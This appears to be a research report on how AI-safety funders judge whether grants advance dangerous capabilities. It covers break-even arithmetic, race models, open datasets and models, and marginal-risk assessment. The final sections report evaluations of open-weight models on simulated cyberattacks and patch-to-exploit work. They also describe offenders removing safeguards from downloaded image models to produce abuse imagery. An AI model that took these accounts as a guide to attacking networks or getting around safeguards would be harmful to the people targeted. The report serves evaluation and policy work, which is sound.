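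One of the 2026 recommenders criticized the fund in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). The author thinks they read no application in full, and reports that recommenders often worked from AI-written summaries. Some recommenders also drew curves for the value of extra money that did not match their views. One had set that value to zero beyond $1.7 million for every applicant, and changed this only after the author objected. The author guesses that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

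The fund's staff replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they divided the closer investigations among themselves. Even so, people who rely on summaries could easily miss that a project would also advance capabilities, because this may depend on technical details.

### Grants that may do harm

Coefficient also funds metascience, the study of how to fund and conduct science better. Faster progress in biology should bring better medicine, but it could also make engineered pandemics more likely. Berger and Oehlsen write that Coefficient therefore devotes about 20% of its metascience portfolio to work that helps biosecurity. They believe this makes the whole portfolio good for biosecurity on balance.

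They do not show a calculation. Since protective work gets 20% of the money, the portfolio lowers risk overall only if an average protective dollar reduces risk more than four times as much as an average dollar of the rest increases it. That is plausible if most metascience has little effect on dangerous research, but nobody outside Coefficient can check it without estimates of both effects.

Coefficient's staff disagree about the size of the risk. Matt Clancy, who leads the fund responsible for metascience, compared the benefits of science with dangers estimated in a forecasting tournament. He found that the benefits were far larger if he set aside the most extreme catastrophes. Coefficient's biosecurity team thinks the forecasts badly underestimate the danger. If the danger is greater, there is more harm to offset, but each dollar spent on protection is also more valuable, so a higher estimate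 alone does not show whether 20% is too little.

Using safety research to offset AI grants would also be difficult, because a dataset has its full effect on capabilities once people download it, while the research may take years or fail.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund considers possible harm grant by grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs its rounds, can refuse to facilitate a grant that recommenders have chosen. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes how SFC now gets outside advice on proposals whose net effect is disputed. In 2026, SFC asked nine organisations to review 30 to 35 proposals and either give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. SFC usually tells recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative, but shows individual answers only to its own staff and the funders.

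The panel's opinions are not binding, although SFC at first told recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, has taken responsibility for that mistake. According to Manifund, he also acknowledged that SFC did not facilitate some of the grants that evaluators recommended in 2026. SFC says it does not want to work with people who advocate violence, or to support work likely to inflame public debate about AI, and neither concern is about capabilities.

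SFC looks for panel members that work in the same area as the proposed grant. These organisations know the subject, but they may also compete with the applicant for money. Four of the nine members agreed to be named: FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The first three received recommendations from the fund in 2025. The other five members are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their interests.

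### A $10 million open dataset

Imagine that an American university asks for $10 million to build a large open dataset for training language models. The dataset would contain text and transcribed speech in 40 languages, along with scientific articles and computer code. Anyone could download it, and the team would record where every item came from so that auditors could check it. The funders' published rules suggest these answers:

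| Funder | Likely answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | No to the whole, perhaps yes to a part | Companies have strong incentives to improve general models themselves |
| Current AI | Yes | The data is open and serves neglected languages |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | A partial grant, if one recommender is keen | The request is about five times its largest recommendation in 2025 |
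| Humanity AI | No | Researchers set the agenda, and the request equals the budget of the whole call |
| Foresight Institute | No | The request is 100 times the top of its usual range, with no clear link to existential risk |
| Sentient Foundation | Perhaps | The data would help open developers, but would take almost a quarter of the programme |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's choice depends on curves showing how much its recommenders value each additional dollar to a project. Suppose one of twelve recommenders values the first dollar for a dataset at 10 points, and the value falls in a straight line to zero at $10 million. If her budget runs out when her other projects are worth 8 points per dollar, she gives the dataset $2 million, where its value also reaches 8 points. If the other eleven see no value in it, the average curve starts below 1 point and the Synthetic Mean Recommender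 probably gives nothing. SFC could then consult its panel and decline to facilitate even the $2 million.

Coefficient and Current AI would still disagree even if they knew the grant's additionality. If companies would soon gather equivalent data themselves, the grant would hardly advance the most capable models, and Coefficient would see little reason to fund it. Current AI would still see a benefit, because companies can keep their data private and the grant would give the public its own.

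If nobody else would gather the data, the grant would add more to what AI can do. That makes it more attractive to Current AI and more worrying to a funder who thinks capabilities are outrunning safeguards. They disagree about whether wider access to capable AI mainly protects people from concentrated power or mainly spreads danger.

Coefficient's market-failure rule could even support the proposal. An open dataset is a public good, and markets supply too few of them because their makers cannot charge the people who download them. Mahajan and Trefethen make a similar argument for the OpenAI Foundation's medical datasets. The rule's result depends on whether the grant is meant to supply datasets or the capabilities they help to produce, since Coefficient believes markets already put too much into capabilities. The part of the dataset in neglected languages has the best chance with Coefficient,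 since it would help people with little buying power.

Coefficient and Current AI would probably agree if the university instead built a benchmark of how often AI systems give dangerous advice in the 40 languages. Coefficient could fund it for visibility and Current AI for accountability.

An applicant refused by one funder might still get support from another. With the applicant's consent, Foresight may pass selected proposals to Lightcone Commons, which uses a process very similar to the S-process. Sandberg notes the risk that one funder will approve what the others reject, and each additional funder increases that risk.

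### Estimates and reviews

None of these funders appears to publish a method for estimating how much a grant would advance AI capabilities. Coefficient comes closest, with Clancy's comparison of benefits and risks and the 20% offset, but both concern science and biosecurity. In its 2025 call for safety research, Coefficient told applicants it might ask how their proposals addressed its main concerns about AI, but the information it listed for full proposals did not include the expected effect on capabilities. Funders could require grantees to report changes in both safety and general capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend for researchers.

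Published reviews of past grants are also thin. In a 2025 article on ten years of its grants, Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to recognise that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. But it wrote the article to attract donors, and the article presents selected successes rather than a full record. The evidence is mostly about use, such as government testers adopting its benchmarks, and the article does not assess whether any of the grants also advanced capabilities.

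Other funders' reviews have different purposes. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* is mainly about how to support organisations. One lesson is that unrestricted grants let organisations adjust to political change and sustain court cases that take years to win. The MacArthur Foundation designs a separate evaluation for each of its programmes and says it publishes the findings as they become available.

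The Survival and Flourishing Fund has unusually good material for a review because its recommenders draw curves that estimate numerically what each grant would achieve before the money is spent. The fund allows recommenders to publish their own curves, and a reviewer could compare them with what grantees went on to do. However, the curves combine all the expected effects of a grant into one value, so they would not show how much harm from capabilities a recommender had allowed for.

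## How could a grant shift the balance between safety and capabilities?

A grant improves the balance if it adds proportionally more to safety work than to capability work. The world spends far more on capabilities, so a grant that adds equal amounts to both can still improve the balance. In the illustrative example below, the capability side of such a grant would need to be 100 times as productive as ordinary capability spending to cancel the benefit. Under other plausible assumptions, that factor falls to single figures, and developers may react to a grant in ways that lower it further.

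### A worked grant

Let S be the world's yearly safety effort and C its yearly capability effort, both in dollars. A grant adds ΔS to the first and ΔC to the second, after allowing for additionality, crowding out and spillover. The ratio S/C rises only if

ΔS/S > ΔC/C

Suppose, for illustration, that S is $2 billion and C is $200 billion. A foundation makes a $100 million grant, and 70% of it is additional, meaning it pays for $70 million of work that would not have happened otherwise. Half of the effect goes to safety and half to capabilities. S and C each rise by $35 million, which is 1.75% of S but only 0.0175% of C. The ratio of S to C rises from 1% to about 1.017%.

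The half of the grant that goes to capabilities may achieve more than $35 million of ordinary spending would. For example, a public dataset could save several companies the cost of building their own. If each capability dollar from the grant achieves as much as k average ones, the grant worsens the ratio only when k is above 100. This threshold equals C divided by S because the grant's effect is split evenly between safety and capabilities. If only 10% of the effect went to safety and 90% to capabilities, the threshold would fall to about 11.

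Additionality can affect the direction of the result only if it differs between the two sides, because equal additionality shrinks both additions by the same proportion. If only 10% of the safety half was additional but all of the capability half was, the grant would add $5 million to safety and $50 million to capabilities, and the factor would be 10.

This arithmetic supports one reason Berger and Oehlsen give for Coefficient Giving's focus on the dangers of AI, which is that the organisation is very small relative to total AI funding. A small funder can noticeably change S but hardly changes C, unless it happens to fund something with an unusually large effect on C. The most likely examples are benchmarks that the whole industry uses as targets and safety techniques that make products more useful.

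### The same grant measured in time

If the balance means how prepared the world is when dangerous AI arrives, a grant's spillover into capabilities does harm by leaving less time for safety work.

In the example, $200 billion buys a year of capability progress. At that average rate, $35 million brings the dangerous capability forward by 0.0175% of a year, or about an hour and a half. The world does about $350,000 of safety work in that time, so the grant adds $35 million of safety work and removes about $350,000.

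Bringing the capability forward by a week would mean losing about $38 million of safety work, slightly more than the grant adds. The grant would break even at 6.4 days, which again requires capability spending 100 times as productive as average. The two tests give the same result because both compare the share of a year's safety work that the grant adds with the share of a year's capability progress that it adds.

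The time reading also assumes that superintelligence arriving earlier is worse. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a well-aligned superintelligence could protect people from other catastrophes, so delay also carries risk. The risk from dangers such as asteroid strikes accumulates with each year of waiting, while the risk from the first superintelligence comes all at once and can be reduced by more preparation. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, so on his figures delay is worthwhile unless human-made dangers such as engineered pandemics add far more.

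### What lowers the break-even factor

The illustrative figure for S is probably too low if it is meant to include developers' own safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic that safety took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026. If the other 94% went to capabilities, the company's C was about 16 times its S. The disclosure covers only one company for one week, and the company decided what to label as safety. But if the whole industry had the same ratio, the break-even factor would be about 16.

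Money also buys safety progress less reliably than the example assumes. Gan models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. He assumes that half of its safety learning, such as what it learns from studying its deployed models, needs no dedicated computing power. The other half has square-root returns, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles the learning. Under these assumptions, doubling the safety budget raises total safety learning by only about a fifth.

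For the worked grant, the first assumption halves the benefit because the extra money speeds up only half of safety progress, while an earlier arrival cuts short all of it. The square-root returns halve the benefit again, so the 1.75% increase in safety spending yields only 0.44% of a year's safety progress, or about 1.6 days, and the break-even factor falls to 25.

| Assumptions | Break-even factor |
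|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 100 |
| Money cannot speed up half of safety progress | 50 |
| The other half also has square-root returns | 25 |
| C is 16 times S, with no other change | 16 |
| All of these together | 4 |

The factors of 50, 25 and 4 apply only to the time reading, since the effort ratio counts spending whether or not it achieves anything. Gan's assumptions about learning are not measurements, but a factor of 4 would matter in practice. Few grants are likely to be 100 times as productive as a company's own research, but a public dataset that saves five companies from each building their own could easily be five times as productive.

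The grant's safety work also has to finish in time. If a project takes five years and the danger arrives in three, much of the $35 million may do nothing to reduce that danger, while a dataset from the same grant could speed up capabilities progress within months.

Neither test measures harm from wider access. An open-weight release may give thousands of people an ability that only a few companies had, without advancing the most capable models. C would not change and no capability would arrive sooner, but misuse could become more likely.

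If a year of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, as McAleese guessed in 2022, the grant's 1.75% of a year lowers it by 0.0175 points, or about 1 in 5,700. A release that raised the risk by more than that would outweigh the benefit, whatever it did to the ratio between safety and capabilities. Far fewer people worked on safety in 2022, so the threshold is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

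### Developers' own safety budgets

Crowding out can also shrink S. Suppose the worked grant pays for safety tests that developers would have partly funded, and they respond by cutting their own safety spending by $20 million. The net addition to S falls from $35 million to $15 million, and the break-even factor falls from 100 to about 43. If the developers move the $20 million into capability research, the factor falls only slightly further, to about 42, because C is so large. If they cut the full $35 million, any effect on capabilities makes the balance worse.

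*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such cuts. In its model, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer chatbots. A chatbot may give bad legal advice and damage an agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce that risk by paying for more safety training data. Each agency's protection depends on its own data plus the provider's data, which counts at a discount. The two kinds of data are substitutes, so an agency has less reason to collect its own when the provider collects more.

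Tsoy's model does not include a donor, but a foundation that published free safety data would play much the same part as the provider, and the agencies would probably cut their own safety spending. The model also suggests where a donor would displace less spending. Competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the provider may spend too little because it cannot charge for the full benefit. A donor would therefore probably do better to support work on the underlying AI model than on each customer's version of it, provided that the AI model's developer does not cut its own budget in response.

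Tsoy's analysis covers ordinary failures such as toxic language and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. Companies lose customers over ordinary failures, so they already spend money on preventing them, and a grant could displace that spending. They have much weaker commercial reasons to study unlikely disasters that would mostly harm other people. Crowding out is therefore likely to be worse for safety work that helps sell products than for work that companies neglect. A funder could require a developer to maintain its own safety spending, but the funder would need to know what the developer would have spent without the grant.

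### How competing developers respond

Developers can also respond to a grant by changing how fast they work or how much risk they take. Berger and Oehlsen report that many current and former employees of leading AI companies feel trapped in a race they would rather run more cautiously. Formal models show how companies can end up in such a race even when all of them understand the danger.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 1, a team considers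 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance of disaster to zero, because neither then gains enough from winning to justify skimping on safety. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking.

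Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which recklessness gives little advantage, building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. A donor could fund any of these, though their model does not include donors. The model also implies a reason not to fund another serious competitor, but this does not apply to a small open-model project with no chance of reaching the frontier first.

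Helping a cautious developer compete can backfire, even though it seems safer than funding a new one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, while safety reduces the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone. In the model, safety can become harder to achieve as performance improves, and the effect of a subsidy depends largely on how much harder it becomes.

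Consider first a programme that makes computing power cheaper for every developer. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing reduces safety whenever

θ > α/β

Here α measures how strongly safety responds to the computing power spent on it, β does the same for performance, and θ measures how much each gain in performance reduces safety. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling the computing power spent on both safety and performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16%. If θ is 0.5 instead, the same doubling raises the odds by about 19%.

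In a model by Jensen and colleagues, a very large subsidy to a single developer makes the race safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may lead rivals to cut back on safety to keep up. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces overall safety. The researchers solved the model for many combinations of parameter values, so these results are patterns rather than mathematical proofs.

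In the model, halving one developer's computing costs is not a very large subsidy, yet doing so for a frontier developer would cost billions of dollars a year. Philanthropic grants therefore fall in the range where subsidies may do harm. But this result applies to computing power that a developer can use as it likes, not to computing power reserved for safety research, such as NVIDIA's gift for British work on AI agents. A donor who can enforce such a restriction avoids part of the problem, unless the developer moves its own computing power from safety to performance.

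Some experimental evidence suggests that trailing competitors take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose it, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A grant that helps one developer pull ahead could therefore make the others less careful, although players in an experiment have much less at stake than companies do.

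Even a grant that makes safety research more productive can lead companies to move faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each wants to arrive early and win a commercial prize, but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The model starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe when all three race, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

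In Gan's model, if safety research becomes 25% more productive and companies keep the same pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But because speed is now less dangerous, the companies raise the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the chance of catastrophe back up to 66%. Across the cases Gan tested in which safety research became more productive, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. If the grant in the worked example lost 30% of its safety benefit, its break-even factor would fall from 100 to 70. This is a rough inference, since Gan measured changes in risk and did not model grants.

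In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach the more encouraging result that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. They model two companies that can speed up or pause at any time, while a safety threshold rises at a constant rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company's capabilities pass the threshold. Both companies race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, and in between either outcome can sustain itself.

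The two papers probably differ because companies have different options in their models. In Gan's model, each company chooses one fixed share of computing power for capability research, so safer technology mainly reduces what a company loses by moving fast. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies watch each other and respond. A company that holds back can still advance as fast as the safety threshold rises, so faster safety progress makes holding back more profitable.

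Faster safety research does not guarantee restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model either. When risk rises steadily above the threshold, racing can persist even if safety advances at almost the companies' maximum speed. The paper treats the speed of safety progress as given, so the idea that a donor could increase it is an inference. In the middle range, where both racing and restraint can last, grants that help companies coordinate could matter more than grants for additional research.

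Models also differ on whether it is safer for companies to know how far their rivals have got, which matters for grants for evaluations. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when both teams know each other's capabilities, because close rivals then know that taking a small risk could win the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions only once. Companies develop many AI models over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can respond seems closer to the current industry. Neither model includes an evaluation that reveals a danger without also showing who is ahead.

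Gan also compares safety research with limits on speed. In his model, a common speed limit for all three companies stretches the race from 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one company slows to the same pace, its rivals slow down only partly and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This suggests that work towards a binding rule could be worth far more to a donor than an improvement in safety research, but its value depends on the chance that such work succeeds, which Gan does not estimate.

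Complete openness would have a similar effect to the common rule. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would have reason to slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, open releases usually come late and leave much research private, and Gan does not model rivals abroad who could use the findings. A foundation that funds an open model outside the leading companies does not create these conditions, because the leaders can still keep their discoveries secret.

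### How much to spend, and how soon

A shortage of safety funding can be large enough to justify grants with some harmful side effects. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares the cost of reducing the risk with the value that people place on their own lives. In his formula, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers:

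- the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which 1% more spending reduces the risk
- the risk itself
- the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption

With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the product is 1.8%. The 180 is based on the value American regulators place on a life, about $10 million.

In a fuller version, Jones assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction about ten years away. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. He calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP, and that spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even when he places no value on future generations. The exceptions mainly combine a low risk with ineffective spending.

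The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with others in the March 2025 draft. Jones values removing all the avoidable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP annually for ten years would cost more than 150% of one year's GDP. The model may therefore understate the cost, which could also affect the 1% result.

One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, or 145 times the illustrative S. If spending on anything like that scale is justified, donors have little reason to fear that safety already has enough money. But Jones takes the development of AI as given and assumes that safety spending never speeds it up. His result therefore supports more safety funding in total, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular grant that also advances capabilities is worth making.

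Gan's paper on computing power suggests that early safety research is worth more, because the knowledge gained protects against every later danger. He considers a developer that makes room for extra safety research by serving its customers less. Doing the extra research at a constant rate lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If the developer does most of its safety research early, with the same total reduction in service, the chance falls to 51%. Donors could infer that they should spend sooner, though Gan's timeline excludes the years before AI can automate coding.

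The same paper tests how much it matters to know in advance how safety research works. Where safety research has no effect on capabilities, a rule chosen without that knowledge comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice made with it, at Gan's standard limit on lost services to customers. Where safety research also advances capabilities, the gap can reach 5.9 points. In Gan's model, this spillover reduces the delay and the loss to customers, so a regulator who knew about it could choose more safety research. That reason differs from the one in the worked grant, but for a donor too, learning whether a project has a spillover may be more valuable than estimating its safety benefits precisely.

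*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) applies similar reasoning to science as a whole, weighing its benefits against the dangers of new technologies. In a 2024 revision, Clancy shortened the assumed lag between scientific advances and the dangers that follow, to match forecasts more closely. The estimated returns fell considerably but stayed strongly positive. Clancy gave an example of the timing problem in an *80,000 Hours Podcast* interview quoted on Good Ventures' website. If better funding methods made science 10% faster, the world might be a year ahead after ten years, and a cheap and dangerous form of genetic engineering could also arrive a year early.

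A year is more than 5,000 times the hour and a half in the worked grant, and at the illustrative rate of spending it would cost $2 billion of safety work. Changes to how a whole field works therefore need much closer scrutiny than a typical single grant. Clancy's positive result also leaves out the most extreme risks. Berger and Oehlsen concede that there is no principled reason to exclude risks just because they are hard to forecast. A funder who takes the forecasts of extinction seriously could reach the opposite conclusion from the same model. AI funders worry mainly about these extreme risks, so Clancy's estimate for science in general gives little reassurance about AI.

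## Do grants for open datasets and open models make dangerous capabilities arrive or spread sooner?

Grants for open language models have probably done little to make dangerous capabilities arrive or spread sooner, because companies already give away much stronger models than these grants fund. Open datasets have had more influence, since companies trained several leading models on them. Narrow scientific data, such as measurements of how biological sequences behave, could matter most, because nonprofit projects can match or lead companies in those areas of science.

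A capability arrives when any AI system first has it, and it spreads when more people gain control of it. A grant can cause one without the other. If a frontier developer trains a closed model on a grant-funded open dataset, a capability may arrive sooner while only the developer controls it. A grant-funded open-weight release can spread a capability that already exists.

### Open data in leading models

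Common Crawl, probably the most important dataset for language models, began as philanthropy. The entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 as a nonprofit that archives web pages, and his family foundation paid for most of its work for years. It supplied about 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020. A small grant for a dataset that nearly every developer uses is the kind most likely to exceed the break-even factor.

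The Pile is a smaller collection, with more than 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code and books. EleutherAI, then an online group of volunteer researchers, published it in December 2020 without a major funder. In 2021, within a year of its release, Microsoft and NVIDIA drew on it heavily to train Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and was one of the largest language models of its day.

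Meta took less from The Pile for its first LLaMA model, released in February 2023. According to Meta's paper on LLaMA, Books3, which is part of The Pile, was one of two book sources that together made up 4.5% of the training mix. About 82% came from Common Crawl, either directly or through a cleaned version called C4.

Open datasets probably saved large AI companies some time but gave them nothing they could not have gathered themselves. Google has crawled the web for its search engine since the 1990s, and OpenAI now runs its own crawler. According to court filings, Meta downloaded books from LibGen, a pirate library. Smaller developers gained more, because they could not easily have built a web archive themselves. That brought more competitors into the field, and in some models of AI races, additional competitors increase the danger.

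### Models built with public money

Governments have also paid for complete models. About a thousand researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, built BLOOM, trained it on a French public supercomputer, and released it in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters. The Swiss model Apertus followed in September 2025, with 70 billion parameters in its larger version. EPFL's *Apertus*, a page from one of the two universities that led the work, puts the public contribution to Apertus and related models at more than 10 million hours of processor time on a national supercomputer, plus money from the board that oversees the universities.

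The OLMo models come from Ai2, a US nonprofit research institute founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. In August 2025, Ai2 announced $75 million from NSF and $77 million from NVIDIA for fully open models (Ai2, 2025). NSF intends the models to serve American scientists. The $152 million total is more than three times the size of the Sentient Foundation's programme for open-source builders.

It is too early to judge most of what this grant has paid for. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the project's new computing systems started work in May 2026, so they cannot have trained Olmo 3, which Ai2 had released six months earlier. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes that release as fully traceable back to its training data. Ai2's newest release, in November 2026, is a set of five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents them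 as a way to study language models with modest computing power, and models that small are far from the frontier.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, gives a rough idea of how far these projects are from the largest companies. The table uses units of 10²⁴ operations.

| Public or nonprofit model | Compute | Leading closed model of about the same date | Compute | Ratio |
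|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (July 2022) | 0.4 | Google's PaLM (April 2022) | 2.5 | 6 |
| OLMo 2 32B (March 2025) | 1.2 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 33 | 28 |
| Apertus 70B (September 2025) | 6.7 | OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) | 66 | 10 |

The figures for BLOOM, PaLM and OLMo 2 use a standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each word fragment of training text. The figures for Claude and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates, and it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Its equally speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is 500, or about 75 times the compute of Apertus.

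Test scores differ widely even between Apertus and other models that anyone can download. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave their model and its open rivals the same tests. The table shows percentage scores on three of the tests.

| Model | Released | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 69.6 | 30.8 | 47.0 |
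| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | 77.9 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 87.5 | 60.3 | 75.6 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 86.6 | 67.8 | 74.6 |

A year before Apertus came out, people could already download a model that was much better at mathematics and programming. Closed models had been ahead for longer. OpenAI reported a score of 86.4% on the general knowledge test for GPT-4 in March 2023, though test conditions vary between developers. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, similarly estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it launched (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

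Before its final training for conversation, Apertus did score higher than every other model in the comparison on one test, XCOPA, which measures everyday reasoning in many languages.

Lack of computing power does not explain why Apertus is weak. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, fewer than Apertus took. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's general index of capabilities, just below GPT-5's 150.

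Part of the difference comes from the rules the Swiss team set for itself. They used only openly available data and removed material whose owners had opted out of AI use, even if an older crawl had already collected it. They also had not yet applied the extra reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that most rival models had received, which improves performance in mathematics and programming.

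The methods behind a funded model could affect the frontier more than the model itself does. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that their changes to the model's design and training improved efficiency by 30–40% in tests on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A 30% saving on a $1 billion training run would be worth $300 million, about twice the OLMo grant. A frontier developer would gain that much only if it had no equivalent method already and the improvement held at much larger sizes. Both conditions are doubtful, but a funder who looks only at a model's test scores would overlook this possible effect.

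### Marginal risk in six steps

Releasing a weak model can still do harm if it gives people something they lacked. One way to check this is to assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a procedure, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. The example here is a criminal group that wants to break into small companies' networks.

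1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. In the example, the group has few skilled hackers and wants to steal data for ransom.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. The group can already buy hacking tools, hire help or try to trick a closed model into assisting.
3. Examine the defences that exist without open models. Companies install security updates and watch their networks, and the developers of closed models ban abusive users.
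4. Look for evidence of added risk, ideally by comparing what the group achieves with the open model and without it.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. If software makers can use the same model to find and fix the flaws first, the danger may pass quickly.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as whether the group can afford the computers that the model needs.

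Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure to earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that it was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. They also found that people who disagreed about the danger had often studied different steps under different assumptions. For instance, a researcher might show that an open model answers dangerous questions but never check whether a web search answers them equally well. Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

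For Apertus, the existing risk in step 2 includes everything people can do with Llama and Qwen. A criminal who wants help with programming would choose one of those, so Apertus adds almost nothing to that threat. Its marginal risk is more likely to come from its strength in languages that other models handle badly. That strength is the grant's intended benefit, but it might also help a fraudster write more convincing messages to speakers of those languages.

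The procedure can miss a large total increase in risk across many releases, because it compares each new model with a world that already contains the earlier ones. For example, twenty releases that each raise a risk by 5% would together multiply it by about 2.7. A funder could guard against this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed past date.

### Evidence of misuse

Most of the newest evidence comes from tests of what open-weight models can do, rather than from evidence that criminals have used them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due to become public. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared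 with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

In another test, the institutes measured how far models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models gained the ability to run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, through about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did not manage this with any. Both results probably overstate the advantage that closed models would give an attacker, because the testers switched off those models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so a real attack would be harder.

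Open models can also make attacks cheap. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

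Evidence of real misuse is strongest for images. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes open-weight models as common in some forms of misuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that removes images of child sexual abuse from the web, reported that offenders were making such images with openly available AI models. These included Stable Diffusion, whose developers had trained it on images linked in an open dataset from LAION, a German nonprofit. The dataset therefore contributed to a serious harm. Open models also clearly added to the risk already posed by closed ones, because the main closed image services blocked such requests, while offenders could remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

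For text and code, the record of misuse is less complete for open models than for closed ones. A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse and publish what it finds, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers of open-weight models cannot monitor how people use them or trace a particular misuse back to its source. A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that open models are safe.

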